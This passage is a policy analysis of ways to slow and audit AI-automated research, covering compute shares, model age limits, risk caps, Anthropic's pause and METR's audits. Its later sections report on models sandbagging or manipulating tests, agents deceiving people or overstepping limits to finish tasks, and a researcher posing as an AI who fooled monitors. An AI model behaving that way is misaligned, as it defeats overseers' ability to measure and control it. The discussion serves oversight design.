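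Companies would have to publish the research they do with the safety share, which is meant to discourage them from using it for capabilities research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, since a lot of work is both. But a company that did capabilities research with this computing power would pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors. However, researchers might avoid running safety experiments on the company's best methods, because they would have to publish those too. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some exceptions for sensitive code, and raise the share once the arrangement worked. Companies could also exploit the customer share by training new models on what their existing models produce for customers, so they would have to agree not to do this.

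The AI Futures Project also points out a basic weakness in its own idea. If the percentages stay constant, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and better AI systems could help with safety research.

An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose that at full speed, AI takes 15 months to get halfway from automated coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, and only three months for the second half. A constant limit makes all research half as fast:

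15 + 3 = 18 months at full speed, and 30 + 6 = 36 months at half speed.

The limit adds 18 months, but 15 of them come in the first half. A limit that left the first half alone and made the second half seven times as slow would also add 18 months, all in the second half. This favors a graduated limit, with a smaller share for capabilities research as models improve. The AI Futures Project recommends that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Companies would then have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests, although the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

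A constant share also loses its force as companies buy more chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027. Their example of a company's disclosure puts the present share at 64%, so the cap would cut it by a factor of about 4.3. But if the company's total computing power tripled every year, the capped share would be as large as the old one after about 16 months:

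64 ÷ 15 ≈ 4.3, and 3^1.32 ≈ 4.3, so it takes 1.32 years.

Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI rapidly builds better AI) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. As one alternative, Westover suggests an absolute limit that new chips would not loosen, such as 10% of what companies spend on computing power at the end of 2026.

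Developers can expand safety research without cutting capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking the necessary computing power from capabilities research with taking it from customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking computing power from customers early lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any capability. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

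If that is right, slowing down adds little once safety research has enough computing power. But this result depends on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan's regulator also must meet a deadline for every capability milestone, so the model can't show what a long pause would achieve. The model does give some support to commitments made in advance. Among the constant shares that Gan tested, choosing one before knowing how well safety methods would work made the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

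### Keeping the newest models out of research

The AI Futures Project's next option limits which models companies can use for AI research. The project's best guess is that companies should be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

This rule tightens automatically when progress speeds up. If progress doubles in speed, a nine-month-old model is as far behind the newest one as an 18-month-old model used to be. At five times the old speed, it is as far behind as a 45-month-old model used to be. Nobody has to estimate the acceleration, so a dispute over whether progress was 1.97 or 2.03 times as fast would not affect the rule. According to the AI Futures Project's modeling, the age limit would allow faster progress than the minimum shares while AI was relatively weak and slower progress once it was strong. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself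 could also accept the rule more easily, because it would impose little burden if they were right.

Under the nine-month age limit, the public would probably get to use each model before it helped to build its successors. The limit would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage that research. But auditors would need to look at what models do inside a company and decide what counts as AI research, which is harder than checking a model's age. The limit also never requires development to stop, since a model becomes eligible after nine months whether or not anyone has shown that it is trustworthy.

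Amodei proposes a shorter waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. He starts from the observation that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow this.

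### A cap on risk

In August, the AI Futures Project preferred a system that capped risk directly. Independent assessors with about as much access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government might then require each company to keep that chance below 1% a month. A company could move faster when it had a strong safety argument, and it would have a reason to choose slower but safer methods.

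One percent a month is a lot, as the group acknowledges. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The risk also accumulates, and with three companies at the limit the totals are:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42% after 18 months, and 1 − 0.99^(3 × 30) ≈ 60% after 30 months.

So if companies used their whole allowance every month, slower development would increase the total risk. A limit on the total would avoid this. If each company had an allowance of 10% for the whole period, a company using 1% a month would reach the limit after about ten months and then have to stop unless it could bring its risk close to zero. A schedule can therefore require a company to stop without setting a capability threshold, as long as the risk the company has already taken counts toward its limit.

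Estimates of existential risk are probably too subjective to rely on this heavily at present. The AI Futures Project warned in August that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. In November Westover, writing for the same group, argued against relying on such judgments now. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so developers might continue with official approval. Westover compares a plan to stop near the danger point to driving toward a cliff and braking at the last moment, when the brakes may work less well than expected.

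### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has started to slow down slightly, though no law or trigger required it to. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases but reserved tougher measures for later dangers. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling for slower progress in capabilities. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

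*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation for the pause: Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

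Lifland (2026) modeled these steps in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the delayed training run can presumably use better methods than it would have in November. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of AI research and four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, those delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

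Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since the delay could cost Anthropic a good part of its lead while hardly changing when AI becomes dangerous. The delay's stated purpose was also to improve security and alignment, so the most important question is how much they improve by January.

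The mathematician Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. After the November essay, Häggström thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because older models could continue the research during each wait.

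Anthropic's response became stricter quickly, over about five months, which suggests that a company can tighten its own limits without a trigger. But Anthropic itself chose the timing, the length and the standard. A competitor couldn't have predicted the delay in October and doesn't know what would cause the next one.

### Conditions set by governments

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, keeps the threshold but proposes a milder response to crossing it. The first step would be to identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds after careful analysis. If a company exceeded one, incentives would shift computing power and staff away from the risky work and toward either spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer.

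Under this system, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues are most concerned that jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos models could happen every week or every day. A limit that prevented this would leave room for a lot of progress. The proposal should appeal to people who doubt that such acceleration will happen, since nothing changes unless it does. But Fist and colleagues leave most of the hard choices for later, including where to set the thresholds. Incentives might also be too weak to influence a company that expected enormous gains from automating its research.

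The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would go further and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, that delay would allow as much progress as three years did at the old rate.

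A limit on how fast capabilities grow could produce temporary pauses without setting a final capability threshold. Suppose a regulator allowed a gain of 20 points a year on a capabilities index. A company that had gained 20 points by August would have to wait until January before training a more capable model. This would solve part of the coordination problem, because the same law would apply to every American developer. The regulator would still need an index that companies couldn't easily manipulate, and it might find out about a gain only after the company had trained the model.

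### Rising duties below a fixed stop

A developer could combine duties that increase as progress accelerates with a fixed limit at which development must stop. The following illustrative hybrid uses the earlier bands, which begin at 1.5 and 2.3 times the old rate of progress, and is meant to prevent development at more than 3.5 times the old rate.

| Estimated acceleration | Duties | Effect on development |
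|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Ordinary safeguards and a published estimate | None |
| 1.5 to 2.3 | Half of the additional duties | No training of a more capable model until they are in place |
| 2.3 to 3.06 | All of the additional duties | No training of a more capable model until they are in place |
| Above 3.06 | All of the additional duties | No training of a more capable model until the company meets published conditions for restarting |

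With METR's spread of errors, an estimate of 3.06 leaves a 20% chance that the true figure is above 3.5. Under the earlier 4-to-1 ratio between the two mistakes, that chance is high enough to require a stop. With the threshold set at 3.06, a company whose true figure was 3.5 would have to stop after 80% of estimates, while one at 2.3 would stop by mistake after about 4%.

Under this scheme, Anthropic would already have had to complete half of the additional duties when it estimated just under 2 in August. By the time it approached the stopping point, it would have detailed logs and a history of published estimates, so its decision then should be better informed than the one in August. Competitors and governments would also know the stopping point in advance.

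The two middle bands contain a weaker stop, which applies only to companies whose safeguards are late. Suppose a company's estimate reaches 2.3 in March, when it has finished only 80% of its duties. It can't train a more capable model until it finishes the rest, but a competitor that prepared in time can continue. OpenAI's partial pause over Astra's hacking ability worked similarly. The weaker stop gives companies a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't help if the required safeguards turn out to be inadequate, so the final stop is still necessary.

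That final stop has some of the same faults as a single trigger. A company with acceleration near 3.06 would have a strong reason to report a lower number. In the earlier tax example, understating acceleration by *m* cost a company $250 million × *m*². If stopping cost it $1 billion, the company would gain from any understatement of less than 2 that avoided the stop, so one with a true figure of 5 could still save money by reporting 3.05. To prevent this, the cost of understating would have to be far higher, or somebody else would have to make the estimate.

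The stop could also come late. A slope fitted to a year of scores lags by six months, so if acceleration rose by 0.1 a month, a measured 3.06 would mean a current figure of about 3.66, which is already past the danger point. A forecast would help, and so would a second trigger that doesn't depend on speed. For example, a company could promise to stop before letting AI agents start a frontier training run without human approval, although people could still approve every run without understanding it.

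A hybrid also has to specify how a stop ends. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, so a purely American stop would probably face heavy pressure to end well before then. Companies might also keep buying chips during the stop. If a company used 64% of its computing power for capabilities research before a one-year stop, and its total computing power tripled during that year, it could restart with only about 21% going to this research without doing more of it than before. Restarting under a limit that loosens gradually would therefore be safer than returning to full speed on a fixed date.

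The rule could let a company restart only after it makes a convincing argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, which is close to what Anthropic's policy already requires in some circumstances. If Westover is right that nobody can yet make such an argument for a dangerously capable model, the stop could last for years, and many companies would abandon the rule rather than wait. Companies would find it easier to stick to more modest conditions, such as finishing specified security work and passing a round of audits, but these would leave more of the danger in place.

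## Disclosure and outside checking

A company's promise to stop at 3.06 times the old rate of progress gives outsiders little assurance if only the company can calculate the rate. Competitors, governments and the public need to see the evidence or hear from someone who has. Like other duties, disclosure can also increase gradually. A company can report more often, give more detail, cover more of the models it uses internally, and show the full report to more people.

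### Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report covers every public model, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model is significantly riskier than every model it has already analyzed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

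The 30-day period for publishing an analysis starts when Anthropic determines that a model is markedly riskier, not when staff first use it. If staff start using a model on March 1 and Anthropic makes that determination on May 1, the public analysis is due on May 31, after three months of internal use. If progress is twice as fast as before, those three months bring as much progress as six months used to.

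Anthropic can leave trade secrets, private information and anything that could endanger the public out of the public version of a report, but it must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report. An outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version is "significantly redacted". Otherwise, outside review is required only if the Trust requests it.

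The condition about redactions doesn't cover evidence that was never included in a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the February report contained no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but that it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic could therefore publish a report that outsiders can't evaluate without having to get an outside review, unless the Trust asked for one.

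The threshold condition is also unclear, because it applies when Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, but the November announcement was about the company as a whole. Read literally, the rule might not cover the next Risk Report, in which case only the Trust could require a review.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still consider the reports valuable, partly because no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic has done more than its own rule requires by letting METR review the automated research sections of the February and August reports, but a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it becomes inconvenient.

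### A graduated version

The next table is only an illustration, and no one has adopted it. Reporting frequency, public detail and outside access depend on the estimated acceleration, using the earlier boundaries of 1.5 and 2.3 times the old rate. The rule for internal models depends on the share of research that AI leads, with boundaries at a quarter and a half, because the opportunities for tampering depend on how much work AI does.

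| Duty | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A report every six months | Every four months | Every two and a half months |
| Public detail | The estimate and its range | Also the method, the baseline and any changes to them | Also the results under other reasonable methods |
| Internal models | A list, with the date each became widely available to staff | A risk analysis within 30 days of that date | A risk analysis before that date |
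| Outside access | One reviewer reads the unredacted report | The reviewer also has standing access to the data | Two reviewers have standing access, and a regulator gets the unredacted report |

The intervals keep the amount of progress per report roughly constant. A company that reports every six months at the old rate of progress should report every 6 ÷ *x* months at *x* times that rate. If *x* is estimated at 1.9, the interval is 3.2 months. Anthropic's range of three to six months happens to suit rates from the old one to double it, but Anthropic chooses where in the range to publish.

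More frequent full reports would be a burden. The blog thezvi describes the August report as 186 pages long and mostly new. A company couldn't easily write a report like that every ten weeks, and few people would read it. Short updates with the current estimate and any changes would be enough between full reports.

Public detail is the hardest of the four to increase, because a description of how a company uses AI for research becomes more valuable to competitors as the AI gets better at it. As automation rises, a company could reasonably show outside checkers much more while showing the public only a little more.

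### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are not public.

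New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model that poses systemic risks, and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The code lists automating AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider. It is less clear how far the code applies to a model that a company uses only internally, because the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market.

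None of these three sets of rules increases a company's duties as its measured automation rises. The main California and New York thresholds depend on computing power and revenue. A company could go from automating a tenth of its research to nine tenths and still have to send California summaries only once a quarter, although those summaries should presumably describe more risk. California's flexible schedule would let a company promise more frequent summaries as its research accelerates.

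### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic is the best available test of whether outsiders could check a graduated scheme. It took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter would occupy them almost all year, and doing the same at five developers would take 12 or 13 people. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle, since METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August. People with the right skills and no ties to the companies are probably scarcer.

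METR had far more access than evaluators usually get. Its September work on Claude Opus 5.5, which METR (2026) describes as preliminary, included ten business days of remote testing. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR didn't intend the work to verify compliance with any threshold. In the longer study, according to Brinsa, some of the most useful information was when each model became available to most employees. A list of these dates would be an easy first disclosure, and it would show how far the company's internal models were ahead of its public ones.

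Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR was therefore well placed to judge what Anthropic's data implied, but less able to confirm that the data was complete.

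METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This right is useful because it lets readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust, though they still can't check them.

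Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. This is a serious reason, because a leaked method for speeding up research could cause the acceleration that the safeguards are meant to control. But the company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

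In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Scientists could then form their own views, other companies could copy safety practices that work, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. Cotra also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify. A graduated scheme would make them less vague by requiring the company to state a number and define it. But it would also make hidden evidence a bigger problem, because the public would have to trust a new number every few months.

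One compromise is to publish most redacted evidence after a fixed delay, such as a year, because research methods go out of date. They do so sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's rules on redactions set no date for lifting the redactions.

Independence is another concern. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free tokens from the company and acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Losing access matters more to a reviewer who has to return every quarter than to one who reviews once. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

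Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. A company without a veto can still redact most of the supporting evidence, so the right to redact matters at least as much as the veto.

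More access also makes the checkers a more attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models in March, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either incident. A scheme that gives checkers more data at higher levels should also require better security from them.

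METR's review of the August report was slow compared with the progress it measured. It appeared on November 5, 113 days after July 15, the date the report covered. If a company at the highest level published every two and a half months, a review that slow would arrive after the next report. Standing access would let the checkers follow the data as it came in.

### Checking a number that keeps moving

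A single threshold is easy to check when a company is far from it. Suppose a company's acceleration is 1.2 and rises by 0.1 a month. It won't reach a threshold of 2 for eight months, so a checker could confirm that it was well below the threshold and wait several months before checking again. Under the earlier linear rule, the company's duty would grow by 5 percentage points every month, and a checker would have to keep confirming the new figure using scores, logs and spending records that only the company has.

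Small understatements would also matter at every point on the scale and leave no visible pattern, so the checker would need to examine how the company made each estimate rather than wait for one that looks suspicious.

A supporter of graduated safeguards can fairly reply that a line at 2 needs the same measurement once a company gets near it. Even with its access to Anthropic, METR couldn't settle which side of the line the July models were on. The single line saved work while no company was close to it, but it no longer does.

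Wide bands are also easier to check than a slope. If a company's estimate is 1.86, near the middle of the band from 1.5 to 2.3, METR's spread of errors gives about an 82% chance that the true figure is in the same band, but only a 68% chance that it is on the same side of a line at 2. If the estimate is 2.3, on the boundary between two bands, the company is about equally likely to belong in either, while there is an 81% chance that it has passed 2. Either method is more reliable when the estimate is farther from the nearest boundary. A company that keeps accelerating will go through two disputed periods with these bands and one with the line, but less depends on each dispute over a band.

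Random checks help with measures of automation. Suppose a company reports that AI leads 26% of its research, and a checker picks 100 pieces of work at random, weighted by hours, and rates them independently. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.086.

That margin is far too wide to tell 26% from 25%, but easily narrow enough to expose a company whose real figure was 50%. Checking 400 pieces would only halve the margin. With wide bands, a fairly small sample is enough unless the company is close to a boundary.

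Speed is harder to check by sampling, because an estimate of acceleration depends on only about a dozen models. A checker can instead recalculate the slope, test how much the result changes under other reasonable choices, and rerun some of the benchmarks.

### Ways to lower the number

Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write, which probably makes its code statistics more trustworthy. But once burdensome duties depend on a measure, the people who produce it have a reason to influence the result, and they can often do so without reporting anything false.

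The simplest way to lower the measured level of automation is to redefine the work. If a company splits the tasks that people still do into many small ones and merges the tasks that AI does, a plain average of the ratings falls. Fixed weights and the linking method used for consumer prices prevent most of this if the checker approves every change to the task list before it takes effect. The checker should also approve changes to the baseline for acceleration in advance. After a change, a company could publish the old and new figures side by side and follow the stricter one for the first year.

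A company could also use timing to delay disclosure. Anthropic chooses when to publish within its range of three to six months, and the date that the report covers can be up to 30 days before publication. A company that expected to start using a much stronger model in October could choose a date in September. It could also put off determining that a model was riskier, since that determination starts the 30-day clock. Having a checker choose the report's date at random would prevent the first delay, and starting the clock when the model became available to most staff would prevent the second.

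A company could also move work to tools that it doesn't log, such as a contractor's agents or an experimental system outside the official count. Sampling the logs won't catch this, because the missing work isn't in them. The checker needs a separate total to compare the logs against, and computing power is the best candidate. Suppose the chips' records show 100 million hours of internal use in a quarter, and the logs of training runs, experiments and agents account for 88 million. The company would have to explain the other 12 million. The check that Anthropic dropped would have looked at a different division of its computing power, but it would have needed similar records. A graduated scheme should require companies to give the checker access to such records.

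AI agents might tamper with the logs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher, standing in for an AI model inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, which offers some reassurance. METR and Redwood Research later found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring too. Companies should therefore send a copy of the logs to storage that neither the agents nor the research teams can edit.

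Tests can underestimate what a model can do. The company might test the model with less computing power or poorer tools than its own researchers use, or the model might recognize the test and deliberately do worse. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. So far, METR's evidence mostly concerns the opposite problem, cheating that makes scores too high. On hard tasks, agents routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people in order to finish, or to look as though they had. Evaluators can find this kind of cheating by reading what the agent did, but deliberate failure is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary failure.

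The best protection is probably to compare tests with real use. If a model succeeds at 70% of the four-hour jobs that staff give it but only 40% of similar test tasks, the gap needs explaining. The jobs may have been easier, or the researchers may have helped. But a large gap that lasted through several reports would justify giving the checker direct access to the model, with the same tools and computing power as the staff. Such access is possible, since METR has tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

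Employees can catch some things that an outside checker would miss. Suppose each of the 200 employees who see an unredacted Risk Report has a 1% chance of noticing a serious misstatement and reporting it:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

The chance that any of the staff will report a problem is lower if they all rely on the same summary or all fear the same consequences. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of noncompliance and promises to protect the people who make them. Reporting would be easier if the scheme required the company to record how it reached each number, because staff could then point to a particular false entry.

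### How much assurance a scheme needs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
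| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 is too weak for a graduated scheme because no test of a single model can establish what share of a company's research AI does. AAL-2 looks like the minimum. METR's study at Anthropic resembled an AAL-2 audit in that METR looked across the company and used a lot of private data, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power.

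One proposal would attach explicit conditions to audit findings and withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would suit a graduated scheme well. A checker could confirm an estimate of 1.9 for three months, or until a stronger model became available to most staff, whichever came first. If nobody had confirmed a new figure by then, the company would move up a band until somebody did. The company would therefore have a reason to promptly give the checkers what they needed.

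Several of their other recommendations address the problems METR ran into. They want auditors to choose their own measures, and they want people to wait for a period before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. If information is too sensitive to share directly, they suggest letting a few auditors read it on site or having AI summarize it. An AI summary would need care here, because the model that wrote it might be the one being audited.

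Even AAL-2 leaves the auditors partly dependent on the company's word. This is tolerable for duties such as extra logging or more frequent reports, since a company would save little by deceiving anyone about them, but much less so for a stop that could cost $1 billion. Only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out serious deception, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. Brundage and colleagues want companies to start early pilots of the higher levels now, so that the methods are ready when someone needs them.

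Until then, the measurement that triggers a stop will be harder to verify than the stop itself. Training a frontier model occupies a large number of chips for weeks, and a checker with access to the computing records should be able to notice if training continues. Confirming that a company has stopped may therefore be possible well before anyone can prove that its estimate should be 2.9 rather than 3.1.
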